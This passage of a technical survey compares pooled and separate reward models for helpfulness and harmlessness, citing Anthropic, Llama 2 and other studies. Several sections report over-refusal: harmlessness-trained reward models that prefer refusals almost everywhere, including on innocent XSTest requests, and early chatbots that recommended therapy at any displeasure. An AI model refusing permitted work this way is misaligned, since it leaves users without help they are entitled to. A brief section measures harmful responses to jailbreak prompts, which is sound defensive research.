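| Pick | 16.7% | 53.3% | 96.0% |
| Push | 61.0% | 86.7% | 100.0% |
| Place | 46.0% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Pull | 5.3% | 58.7% | 98.0% |

No model trained on a single task could have distinguished size from colour, because the two always varied together in its training pairs. In the pooled data, the preferred colour in two tasks was the reverse of that in the other two, while the preferred size stayed the same, much like length and answer quality in the leaf and tax pairs. Pooling only picking and pushing hardly helped, though, with 16.7% and 67.3%. The model receives the task description, so it could still learn "red when picking, blue when pushing", a shortcut that is presumably harder to maintain across four tasks. The four-task pool also had more data, which may explain some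 of the gain.

In a two-task version, increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 pairs per task barely improved the ordinary pooled model, while ReCouPLe kept improving and reached 91.3% on picking with swapped colours. However, each figure is an average of only three runs, and a program generated all the preferences and reasons from the simulator's true rewards or the known cube sizes. Human reasons would be vaguer and sometimes wrong.

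### Pretraining on public preferences

Pooling can also happen in stages. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced preference model pretraining, a stage between learning to predict text and learning from the target task's pairs. In this stage, the model trains on comparisons drawn from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, where votes and reverted edits show which text people preferred. Models pretrained this way needed fewer human comparisons on the target task to reach a given accuracy.

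This follows the two steps of the theorems. The model learns the features from the public data, then uses the scarce target data mainly to learn the weights. It also doesn't have to satisfy both standards at once, since the last stage of training uses only the target's pairs.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach up in *WorldPM*, training models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs from public forums. The benefit depended on the kind of judgement. The models got steadily better at detecting responses with deliberately deceptive features as data and model size increased. Mainly the larger models got better at judging responses to questions with well-defined answers. Performance showed no scaling trend on subjective preferences, as expressed by a limited number of people or AI judges.

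A likely reason is that forum votes and the subjective tests measure partly different things. Nearly every community values correctness, so a model trained on votes about programming questions can learn a feature that is useful elsewhere. But how brief or chatty a reply should be depends on who is judging, and millions of votes from other people can't settle it. In terms of the rates, extra forum data reduces the error from learning the features but not any bias.

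Fine-tuning on the target's own preferences can correct some of that bias. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained models on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. This broadly improved generalisation at all three sizes, by more than 5% on many of the important subtasks.

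## One model for helpfulness and harmlessness, or two

Researchers have studied pooling most closely for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both standards apply to the same chatbot and often to similar requests. People prefer a full answer to a refusal when a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, but most people prefer the refusal when the user asks how to get blood out before the police arrive.

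### Why the two standards pull apart

Suppose one feature in the hidden representation measures how fully a response does what the user asked. The preferred response usually scores higher on this feature than the rejected one for ordinary requests, and lower for harmful ones. The differences between preferred and rejected representations then tend to have a negative inner product across the two kinds of pair, so by the one-step formula, training on one kind undoes some of what the model learned from the other. A model trained on only one kind should do worse than chance on the other.

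The final layer needs a feature that combines prompt and response, such as "this response complies with a harmful request". A feature that only detects a harmful request has the same value for both responses, so it cancels out of the reward gap.

Suppose 74% of pairs come from ordinary requests and have a difference of (1, 0), where the first number is compliance and the second is the combined feature. The other 26% come from harmful requests, where the rejected response complies, and have a difference of (−1, −1). Training uses the same setup as the ten-pair memorising example. After one step the weights are 0.24 and −0.13, and the model ranks the compliant response first in every pair. It ranks the harmful-request pairs correctly only from the eighth step, when the second weight exceeds the first in magnitude. A network that represents the combined feature weakly would need more steps.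 Without that feature, the model can at best rank all the ordinary pairs correctly and all the harmful-request pairs wrongly.

On this account, the conflict should be milder in larger models, which probably represent such combinations more clearly.

### Mixing the two kinds of data

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic measured the conflict in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some crowdworkers chatting with language models asked for help and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. Others tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, so the team trained the reward model to prefer the other reply. The main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The team trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

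The first experiment fixed the total at 42,000 comparisons and varied the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Models trained on only helpfulness or only harmlessness data scored far below chance on the other, as expected from the negative inner product. Models trained on mixtures could learn both, and the accuracy of larger models depended less on the exact proportions.

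Fixing the total complicates the comparison with single-standard training. In an even mixture, each standard has only 21,000 comparisons, so some of the lost accuracy could come from having less data. The second experiment avoids this problem by changing only the weight λ on the harmlessness loss:

$$L = L_{\text{helpful}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{harmless}}$$

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one.

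Bai and colleagues suggest that a pooled model may first classify the request and then score the response by the matching standard. To test how well a model's activations separate the two kinds of request, they fitted a simple distribution to the activations for helpfulness prompts and measured how far other prompts lay from it. In the middle layers of the 52-billion-parameter model, a random prompt from the harmlessness data lay farther out than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time, and smaller models did worse. With ten harmful examples to learn from, the figure rose to 94% for the largest model and 86% for the smallest. Even the smallest model's activations therefore contain a good deal of information about the kind of request. Its difficulty may lie more in combining that information with what the response does than in recognizing the request.

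Pooling also affected calibration slightly. Models trained on helpfulness alone were very well calibrated, meaning they were right about as often as their reward gaps predicted. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. Their reward gaps slightly understated the differences between responses, so they were right a little more often than the gaps predicted.

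Adding another task doesn't always cause this problem. When Bai and colleagues added the summary comparisons from the Stiennon project to their training data, their large models did as well on both tasks as models trained on each alone. Labellers' preferences for accurate summaries don't train a model to score refusals higher or lower.

### How the labels add to the conflict

Bai and colleagues think their data collection caused part of the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers kept choosing the more harmful reply, so the conversations got worse as they went on. Beyond the first turn, the models learned what to avoid but had no examples of sophisticated replies to harmful requests.

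When replies are judged only on harm, a model easily learns to refuse flatly, and it is hard for another reply to score better. Early language models trained with these reward models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team reduced the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They wanted a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". They advised other developers to have workers choose the better reply instead. Workers need careful instructions for this, because some had found it confusing to provoke harmful replies while picking the least harmful one.

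If this diagnosis is right, better labels would reduce the conflict between the two standards. A reply that declines to help with a crime but engages with the user's problem has some of the qualities preferred on ordinary prompts, so helpfulness and harmlessness pairs would reinforce some of the same features. Bai and colleagues didn't collect the alternative labels, so they couldn't say how much conflict would remain.

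Later work on language models fits the diagnosis. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), more than 30% of a model's responses to pure safety prompts got the lowest possible helpfulness score, and sampling more responses didn't raise the best scores. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that comes close to encouraging hostage negotiation. Unsafe responses earn nothing, while safe responses earn more the more helpful they are, and indirect help, such as offering a safe alternative, also counts.

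### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how annotators first produced over 1.4 million comparisons, following separate guidelines for each goal.

Both models were trained on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons plus, it appears, an equal amount of data sampled from Meta's safety comparisons and from open datasets. The safety model used 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data was especially useful on pairs where both responses were safe, presumably because such pairs can't be ranked by safety alone.

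| Test set | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta helpfulness | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Meta safety | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Anthropic helpful | 72.0% | 55.4% |
| Anthropic harmless | 71.0% | 74.7% |

Each model did best on its own kind of data. Touvron and colleagues say this may be due to the tension between the standards, since a single model would also have to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones. But a model trained on more data of one kind will usually do better on that kind even without interference. The comparison doesn't include a third model trained fully on both datasets, which would be needed to show interference.

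The helpfulness model comes closest to being that third model, and it was only 1.7 points behind the safety model on Meta's safety test. The gap was larger on pairs where annotators had called one response significantly better, with the helpfulness model wrong 10.1% of the time and the safety model wrong 5.7% of the time.

Neither model fell below 50%, unlike the single-standard models that Bai and colleagues trained. Partial pooling probably helped. Meta's safety data also contained less outright conflict, because only 18% of the pairs paired a safe response with an unsafe one. Both responses were safe in 47% of pairs and both were unsafe in 35%, so most choices depended on a finer distinction than whether to comply.

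The team also saw no negative transfer from the open preference datasets, which included forum votes and summaries. They kept this data in the mixture, hoping it would help the reward models generalise and make their weaknesses harder to exploit.

For reinforcement learning, Meta combined the safety score R_s and the helpfulness score R_h, both between 0 and 1, as follows:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is flagged, or if } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

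The team had flagged prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. On the safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses, so the team relied heavily on the flags to catch the rest. They then applied a logit function to the combined score and rescaled it before training.

On unflagged prompts, Meta's rule switches abruptly between the two scores. A response with a helpfulness score of 0.95 gets a reward of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, but 0.95 if its safety score is 0.16. Safe RLHF, which also trains separate models for reward and cost, trades off helpfulness and safety more gradually. On flagged prompts, Meta's rule ignores the helpfulness score, so a thoughtful refusal gets a higher reward than a curt one only if the safety model scores it higher. The 10% of helpfulness data in the safety model's training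 set may also affect how it scores refusals.

### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, ran the comparison missing from the Llama 2 results, though on much smaller models. They used six pretrained language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2, a newer family whose models have 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each one on the helpful part of Anthropic's data, on the harmless part and on both together. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which produced 54 reward models.

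The pooled models trained on the full dataset, so they had as much data for each standard as the separate models did. Tanwar and Atanasova tested all of them on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 safety tasks from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over the six base models:

| Task | Helpful model | Harmless model | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy (strong against weak answers) | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
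| LLMBar Neighbor (tempting wrong answers) | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |
| Checking maths solutions | 71.6% | 47.5% | 78.9% |
| Do Not Answer (should refuse) | 11.2% | 88.7% | 31.2% |
| XSTest (should refuse) | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest (should respond) | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that pooled models frequently do worse than separate ones, but the gap was small on the helpfulness tasks. The pooled models averaged 50.4% and the helpful models 51.3%, and the pooled models scored higher on six of the 17 tasks. Their largest deficit was seven points on the easy part of MT-Bench, a difference of two pairs out of 28.

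Nearly all the drop was on safety, where the pooled models averaged 60.6% and the harmless models 70.8%. The mix of training data probably explains some of this. Touvron and colleagues counted 122,387 helpfulness comparisons and 43,966 harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's public dataset, so about 74% of the pooled training data was about helpfulness. Tanwar and Atanasova didn't vary this proportion or reweight the loss.

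The harmless models are also a poor target, because they reached their high scores by preferring refusals almost everywhere. XSTest shows this by testing two kinds of request: those that deserve a refusal, and innocent ones that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. The average score across the two kinds is 51.4% for the helpful models, 52.2% for the harmless ones and 75.0% for the pooled ones, so neither kind of separate model can handle both by itself.

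A fairer rival to the pooled model would be both separate models plus a router that decides which of them should score each prompt. If the router is right with probability q, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, their average accuracy on XSTest is

$$95.0\,q + 8.6\,(1-q)$$

per cent. This exceeds 75.0% when q is above 0.77. Within the SmolLM2 family, the router would have to be right 70% of the time to beat the pooled model at 135 million parameters, and 84% of the time at 1.7 billion. The alarming words in XSTest are there to fool exactly this kind of classifier, so 84% might not be easy to reach.

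Some of the harmless models' best helpfulness results came on LLMBar tasks with superficially attractive wrong answers, and Tanwar and Atanasova infer that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to deception. But the same models preferred the weaker answer in 82% of the AlpacaEval Easy pairs. A simpler explanation for both results is that harmlessness training may have given full, eager answers a negative weight. This works as a response-only feature and helps when the eager answer happens to be the wrong one.

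### What the retention score measures

Tanwar and Atanasova also wanted to know how much of what the separate models had learned survived pooling. Write C_H, C_S and C_HS for the sets of test items that the helpful, harmless and pooled models get right. Their measure is

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

or the share of items solved by at least one separate model that the pooled model also solves. It averaged 0.57 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on the safety tasks, which they describe as low.

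The problem with retention is that its denominator includes every pair that either separate model gets right. When the two models prefer opposite responses, one of them is right on nearly every pair. If they disagreed on every pair, the denominator would be the whole test, and retention would equal the pooled model's accuracy. On LLMBar Neighbor the two were close, with retention at 24% and accuracy at 21%.

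An exact copy of the helpful model, used as the pooled model, would keep everything the helpful model had learned, yet its retention on LLMBar Neighbor would be between 0.24 and 0.32 with the accuracies in the table. A low score there mostly reflects the pooled model's agreement with the helpful model on pairs that the helpful model gets wrong.

The averages are also close to plain accuracy (0.57 against 50% on helpfulness and 0.62 against 61% on safety). Two models trained on the same data with different seeds would also disagree on some items. Tanwar and Atanasova used three seeds for every model but don't report retention between them, so it is hard to say how far below 1 a good score would be.

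Some of the losses are real. On dangerous requests that a model should refuse, the harmless models were right 95.8% of the time and the pooled models 41.6%. But accuracy already shows this loss without the extra measure.

### Neurons that both kinds of model use

In the second half of the study, Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the conflict inside the networks. For each model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that model's own kind of data. About 50% of the neurons selected in either the helpful or the harmless model were selected in both. Drawing neurons at random, while matching the number selected from each layer, gave an overlap of 30%.

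The overlap isn't due to chance, but it may come from pretraining rather than preference training. The helpful and harmless models started from the same pretrained network, and a neuron that was very active on any sort of chat text would probably stay active in both. The most active neurons in the pretrained network would be a stricter baseline than random draws.

Tanwar and Atanasova next set the selected neurons to zero. In the harmless models, accuracy fell by about 12 points on safety tasks and rose slightly on helpfulness tasks. In the helpful models, accuracy fell by 7 points on helpfulness tasks and rose by about 5 on safety tasks. They take the gains as evidence that each set of neurons suppresses the opposite behaviour.

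General damage to the models would produce the same pattern. Each kind of separate model is far above chance on some tasks and far below it on others, so anything that makes its scores noisier will move its accuracy towards chance on both. On all 17 RewardBench tasks, where the model chooses between two responses, average accuracy moved towards 50% for both kinds of model.

Removing neurons from the pooled models tells us more. These are the changes in average accuracy, in percentage points:

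| Neurons set to zero | Safety tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by the helpful and harmless sets | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Only in the harmless set | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Only in the helpful set | 0.0 | −0.8 |

With a 50% overlap, the shared group is twice as large as either of the other groups, but that isn't enough to explain such a difference. The pooled models clearly depend on the shared neurons.

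To test whether the two standards compete for these neurons, Tanwar and Atanasova copied activations from the helpful model into the pooled one, then did the same from the harmless model. A task scored +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had any effect. The average for the shared neurons was −0.50 on safety tasks, which shows clear opposition, but only −0.04 on helpfulness tasks, which shows almost none. For randomly chosen neurons, the averages were 0.375 and 0.09. The score ignores the size of each change, so a tiny change counts as much as a large one.

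Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the shared neurons hold incompatible representations and that interference among them is a key reason the pooled models lose accuracy. The safety results are consistent with that but don't establish it. Most of the selected neurons are in late layers, and Nadaf's experiments suggested that late layers mainly output a score that earlier layers have largely determined. If so, copying the late activity of two models with opposite preferences into a third would push its score in opposite directions, even if the third model had reconciled the two standards well. A better test would be to give each standard its own neurons during training and check whether accuracy recovers. Tanwar and Atanasova propose disentangling the shared neurons as a next step.

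### Is interference a matter of model size?

Bai and colleagues found that large models cope better with mixed data, and they warned that conclusions drawn only from small models could be wrong for large ones. The largest model in Tanwar and Atanasova's study has 1.7 billion parameters. Their validation results, which use held-out pairs from the data each model trained on, show what happens within that range:

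| Base model | Helpful model | Harmless model | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% |

Pooling lowers scores by about 6 points in the smallest SmolLM2 model, about 4 in the next and 1 in the largest. GPT-2 shows no such trend, since the large version does no better than the small one. Something may have gone wrong in training GPT-2 large, though. Its helpful model was worse than GPT-2 medium's, its pooled runs varied far more between seeds than any others, and the study lists one learning rate for all sizes.

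The SmolLM2 models seem to show the same convergence on the eight safety tasks. At 135 million parameters, the pooled model averaged 50.7% and the harmless model 69.3%. At 1.7 billion, they averaged 72.1% and 72.5%. This average makes the pooled model look better than it is, because large gains on the innocent requests that the harmless model wrongly refuses offset large losses on refusals.

Five of the tasks consist only of harmful requests, which a model should refuse. The larger pooled model was much better at preferring refusals on these, and its deficit against the harmless model fell from 41 points to 19. On the two tasks with harmless requests, which a model should answer, the pooled model improved only from 61.9% to 66.4% as size increased, while the helpful model improved from 86.8% to 96.5%. Greater size seems to have removed most of the interference on familiar data but less of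 it on these harder tests.

The direct evidence above 1.7 billion parameters still comes from Bai and colleagues' 2022 work. There is no known comparison from 2025 or 2026 of pooled and separate reward models trained on the same helpfulness and safety data at 7 billion parameters or more.

Some recent systems use separate models for helpfulness and safety. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness model trained on 66,000 preference pairs and a safety model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a helpfulness model with 70 billion parameters and a safety model with 8 billion. Separate models are also convenient when one kind of data comes as comparisons and the other as yes-or-no labels, or when a developer wants to use less computing power for safety scoring, so interference may not be the reason for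 either choice.

Pooled models of similar size, such as Liu and colleagues' Skywork model, also perform well. But that team didn't train separate helpfulness and safety models on the same pairs, so their results don't show whether two models would have done better.

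## Pooling across domains, languages and groups of annotators

Most tasks that developers pool conflict less than helpfulness and harmlessness do. For example, a reward model that learns to spot wrong steps in physics solutions should be at least somewhat useful for chemistry.

When pooling lowers accuracy on a task, the network may have too little capacity to compute the features that all the tasks need. A larger network then fixes the problem, as seemed to happen with the SmolLM2 models on familiar data. Another possible cause is very unequal amounts of data, which let the largest task dominate the average gradient. Longer training or a heavier weight on the small task's loss should help. People judging one task may also prefer the kind of response that people judging another task reject. A network with enough capacity can learn both standards if the input shows which one applies, but otherwise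 more capacity or data won't help.

An unequal mixture alone mostly slows learning on the small task. But when the model can't fit both tasks, the mixture also determines which one it gets wrong.

### Charts, tables and vector graphics

*Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the clearest comparisons of pooled and single-task training. It introduces a reward model for tasks in which a language model receives a picture of a chart, table or vector graphic and writes code to reproduce it. A program renders the code as a new picture. The reward model then lists the differences between the two pictures and rates the severity of each, and the reward falls as the total severity rises. The reward model learns from annotated pairs of pictures instead of preference pairs, but the question of whether to pool tasks is the same.

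The team trained the same 8-billion-parameter model separately on 104,000 chart examples, 125,000 table examples, 111,000 vector graphics and all three sets combined. They tested each version on 1,335 new picture pairs with expert-checked annotations. The scores below are strict F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of the real errors and reports few false ones.

| Training data | Charts | Tables | Vector graphics |
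|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.3 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Charts only | 40.1 | 17.2 | 11.3 |
| Tables only | 17.1 | 53.6 | 14.1 |
| Vector graphics only | 16.4 | 11.4 | 26.4 |
| All three | 39.9 | 56.4 | 28.3 |

Pooling improved the scores on tables and vector graphics and lowered them only very slightly on charts. The model's severity totals also agreed better with the experts' totals on all three tasks. However, the pooled model had 340,000 examples, about three times as many as each single-task model. Adding the other tasks' data helped, but adding 215,000 more table examples instead might have helped tables even more.

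Liu, Ding and colleagues attribute the gain to kinds of error that the tasks share. For example, they suggest that what the model learns about text recognition and layout from tables carries over to charts. Their results only partly support this, because charts are the one task where pooling didn't raise the F1 score. Training on tables alone also more than doubled the base model's score on vector graphics, although text errors make up about 65% of the errors in the table test and under 2% in the vector graphics test. Some of the transfer probably comes from a more general skill, such as comparing two pictures closely, or just from learning the expected format for reporting errors.

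The team then used two of these reward models to train a language model to convert pictures of tables into text. The language model's average over seven measures was 76.8 before training, 78.6 after training with the table-only reward model and 79.5 after training with the pooled one. The pooled reward model gave better results on six of the seven measures and worse on the other (78.1 against 79.4). Its 0.9-point lead is small, and the team reports no margin of error for it, but it agrees with the benchmark scores.

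The labels in this pool are unlikely to conflict. A missing bar is an error in a chart regardless of the standard for tables, and each picture shows which task it belongs to.

### From maths to law

A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution instead of the solution as a whole. Most such models are trained only on maths. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they work beyond maths, using college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and each solution counted as a vote for its answer. Plain voting gave every vote equal weight, while weighted voting weighted each vote in proportion to the reward model's score for the solution's weakest step.

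VersaPRM is the team's own maths-only reward model, trained further on about 84,000 solutions from all 14 subjects. The last two columns show the percentage-point gain over a plain vote.

| Subject | Plain vote | Maths-only model | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 62.4% | +3.0 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Biology | 75.4% | +1.0 | +4.6 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.0 | +7.9 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | +0.5 | +4.3 |
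| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +1.5 |

The maths-only model helped with physics about as much as with maths, and much less with the other subjects. VersaPRM did better on all of them, but the comparison is unequal because VersaPRM was trained on all the maths model's data plus 84,000 solutions to questions in the same format as the test.

Zeng and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with equal amounts of data. They trained one copy of the maths model further on only the maths part of the new data, and another on a random sample from all subjects. The mixed sample gave better results outside maths and slightly better results on maths too, according to a graph without exact figures.

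The maths result is surprising because fewer than a tenth of the questions in the mixed sample would have been about maths. But the starting model had already trained on a separate maths dataset, so more maths may have added little. The experiment shows that mixed data was more useful to a model already trained on maths than the same amount of extra maths data. A fair test of pooling against specialisation would start both models from a network with no reward training.

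The team also trained an ordinary Llama model on the 14-subject data and compared it with VersaPRM, which had been trained on maths first. The maths training improved results on maths and made little difference elsewhere, so it doesn't seem to have interfered with the other subjects. That makes sense if the standard for a false step is the same in every subject. A lack of knowledge may limit results more than interference does. A version built on a Qwen model specialised in maths did worse after the same 14-subject training, which the team attributes to its weaker general knowledge.

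### English labels for other languages

Preference data is much easier to find in English than in most other languages. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether a reward model trained only on English would also work for other languages. They machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, trained one reward model on each language's version of the pairs, and tested each model on a translated RewardBench.

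These are the average accuracies for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The last column is calculated from the published scores and leaves out the reasoning part of RewardBench, which is one of four.

| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on English | Difference | Difference without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | +4.3 | +3.5 |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | +6.0 | +4.9 |
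| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | +4.3 | +1.4 |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | +4.6 | −2.8 |

The English-trained models scored higher on average in every language, and a Qwen model of the same size showed the same pattern. For Korean and Chinese, most of the advantage came from reasoning, which on RewardBench means maths and code. On ordinary Chinese chat, the English-trained Llama model was 14 points worse than the Chinese-trained one, and the English-trained Qwen model was 11 points worse. Training on English pairs evidently didn't give the models everything they need to judge Chinese conversation.

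Hong and colleagues attribute the English advantage to changes in the hidden representation. They gave each model the same passages in five languages and measured how far the resulting vectors had collapsed towards a single direction. English training kept the vectors closest to those of the original language model, and Korean training collapsed them the most. This fits the earlier evidence that reward models generalise better when training changes their pretrained features less.

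Translation is another possible explanation. The English models were trained on original text and the others on machine translations, which may have garbled some of the code and mathematical notation. Separating the effect of language from that of translation would require pairs first written in Korean or Chinese.

The advantage carried over to training a language model with DPO. When both kinds of reward model labeled the training responses, the English reward models' labels gave better results in three of the four languages and tied in Chinese. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) reports a similar finding for summaries and open-ended dialogue. Both human and language-model judges sometimes preferred a language model aligned with a reward model from a different language to one aligned with a reward model from the same language.

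These experiments test transfer, since none of the reward models was trained on several languages at once. They suggest that adding English pairs to a small dataset in another language would help, but a developer would also want some native chat data in the pool.

### Uneven accuracy across scenarios

A broad pool of training data doesn't guarantee even performance. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with 37 scenarios for helpfulness, such as translation and emotional support, and 12 for harmlessness. It contains more than 18,000 preference pairs, based on real users' prompts and responses from 14 language models. GPT-4 scored the responses, and its choices matched those of human annotators on about three-quarters of a sample of 200 pairs.

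The benchmark also has a best-of-N test, in which a reward model must score the best response above every other response on the list. These are the results for four scalar reward models:

| Reward model | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, best-of-N | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.8% | 67.9% | 69.3% | 54.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 62.7% | 75.9% | 60.3% |
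| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4% | 60.4% | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 65.3% | 47.2% | 72.1% | 56.1% |

Eurus was the most accurate of the eight scalar models on helpfulness pairs but only fifth on harmlessness pairs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that current reward models generalise unevenly across scenarios. The models differ in their base networks, data and training objectives, so the benchmark can't show how much of the unevenness comes from pooling. The newer Skywork model seems to have the same problem, judging by its results on RMGAP.

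RMB has so many scenarios because people's standards change with the request. Conciseness is good in a summary but not necessarily in a short story. The response to a request for help with a violent crime should be a firm refusal, while the response to someone who mentions self-harm should also show care. In each case, the prompt shows which standard applies.

### When nothing in the prompt separates the groups

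Suppose two groups of people compare a brief answer with a long one. The first group supplies 70% of the pairs and prefers the brief answer with probability 0.9. The second supplies 30% and prefers it with probability 0.2. A reward model that can't tell the groups apart learns from the mixture, in which the brief answer wins with probability

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$$

The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.69, which gives a reward gap of log(0.69/0.31) = 0.80. Separate models would learn a gap of 2.20 for the first group and −1.39 for the second.

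| Design | Reward gap | Accuracy, first group | Accuracy, second group | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.80 | 90% | 20% | 0.62 |
| Separate | 2.20 and −1.39 | 90% | 80% | 0.38 |

The pooled model always predicts the first group's preference, though with less confidence than that group's choices justify. Its gap differs from 1.12, the average of the two separate gaps, because the model fits the average of the groups' probabilities, and a group's probability can't rise above 1 however strong its preference is.

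More data only brings the estimate closer to 0.80. A larger network doesn't help either, because its input doesn't show which group a pair came from.

Rebalancing the data also helps little. If both groups have equal weight, the brief answer wins with probability 0.55 and the gap shrinks to 0.20, but the model still picks the brief answer for everyone. It switches to the long answer only when the first group's share falls below 43%, and then it is wrong for the first group 90% of the time.

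If the prompt identifies the group, the network can learn both gaps by combining that clue with length. A less reliable clue helps much less. If the clue indicates the right group 80% of the time, the best gaps are 1.60 when it indicates the first group and −0.17 when it indicates the second. Overall accuracy then rises from 69% to only 72%, compared with 87% when the clue is always right.

### Hidden context

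Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. The labeller's identity is one example, and the instructions the labeller followed are another. They prove what a reward model learns from such data if it has unlimited comparisons between random pairs of responses and can represent any scoring function. It ranks the responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. For a response a in a set A, this is

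$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

where p(a,b) is the probability that a randomly chosen labeller prefers a to b. The Borda count is therefore the average chance of winning against the other responses in the set (the formula also includes a tie with itself, which makes no difference to the ranking).

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons scores the majority's choice highest when there are only two responses, but it may not when there are more. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B and C with probability 0.6 each, for an average of 0.6. B beats A with probability 0.4 and C every time, for an average of 0.7. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although 60% of labellers prefer A. Without C in the comparisons, A would score higher than B. The result of pooling labellers' preferences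 thus depends partly on which responses they compared.

The Borda count also gives little weight to how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, but the minority who need it would benefit greatly from the information. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from the information and 20% gain 10, users gain 1.2 on average, but 80% of comparisons still favor omitting it. The reward gap is then −1.39, and a chatbot trained on this reward would learn to leave the grant out.

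A better loss function can't fix this. The paper proves that no method can always recover the average value of each response from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because very different values can produce the same choices. But if hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every response, the reward model's ranking matches the ranking by average value. Ordinary carelessness by annotators is therefore much less of a problem than two groups with opposite tastes.

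To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each response a range of possible scores instead of one. They calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. The rest comes from the spread of possible scores for each response, which should grow when labellers disagree for reasons missing from the model's input. On Anthropic's data, r² was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 for one trained on both. A second version of the method also gave its lowest r² for the combined data.

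The drop shows that the combined labels were harder for the model to fit, but the prompts may still have contained the missing information. Bai and colleagues could often use a large model's activations to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones, so a larger reward model might have been able to infer which instructions the labellers had followed.

A developer can also use the spread to score each response near the bottom of its range, which penalises responses that some labellers would strongly dislike. The team tried this on the combined data with pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The share of pairs in which the harmful response scored higher fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

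### Features that people like in one dataset and dislike in another

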